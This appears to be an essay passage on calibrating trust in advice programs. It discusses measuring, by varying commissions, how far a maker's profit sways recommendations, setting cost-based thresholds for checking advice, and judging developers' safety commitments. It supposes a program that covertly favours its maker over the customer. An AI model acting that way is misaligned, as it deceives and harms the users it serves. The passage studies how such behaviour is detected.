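An inspector can estimate how much the maker's profit influences a program's advice by varying that profit and nothing else. Suppose the inspector runs 1,000 customers' details through the program, then runs them again with different commissions. If 80 recommendations change, and at most a handful change in a repeat run with the same commissions, then commissions decide about 8% of the recommendations. A customer who expected them to decide none would be trusting the program too much in this respect, and one who expected 30% would be too suspicious.

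The number comes from many recommendations, so a customer couldn't work it out from her own. Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point about a common test of understanding, in which people try to predict a model's individual outputs. The test doesn't show whether a model upholds contracts about properties that appear only across a large sample.

The inspector's figure also covers only the gain the inspector thought to vary. The maker might also profit by selling customers' data or by favouring an insurer it owns. A general claim such as "this program serves me" covers conflicts of interest that nobody has thought of, and no finite set of tests can measure them all. Trust in such a claim can still be calibrated, as a weather forecaster's probabilities are. Of the programs a customer gives a 90% chance of serving her, about 90% should do so. But a forecaster finds out the next day whether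 it rained, while a customer may never learn whether a program served her. If investigators expose only some of the slanted programs, people who learn from the exposed cases will be too trusting.

She doesn't need an exact probability to decide whether to check a recommendation. Suppose checking takes time worth 12 to her, and a program that puts its maker first would choose a policy that costs her 300 extra in 80% of the cases where interests conflict. Ignoring ordinary mistakes, not checking such a program would cost her 240 on average in those cases. She should therefore check whenever interests might conflict and she thinks the chance that the program puts its maker first is above 12/240, or 5%. At 10% she should check, and she can stop once one clear good result has lowered that chance to 2%. If a bad policy cost her 3,000 extra, the threshold would fall to 0.5% and she should keep checking.

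Calibrated trust in a developer is harder to define. Jacovi and colleagues think whether such trust is warranted is an ill-defined question, because trust in a developer is trust between people, and people may fail for reasons that reflect neither their ability nor their intent, such as catching a cold. But users can still apply part of their test by asking whether their trust would fall if the developer stopped keeping its commitments. It would fall only if someone noticed and was free to say so. METR, for example, can publish findings about Anthropic's practices. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's first four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, so a user who trusted OpenAI because of those assessments might keep trusting it after it stopped following those practices.
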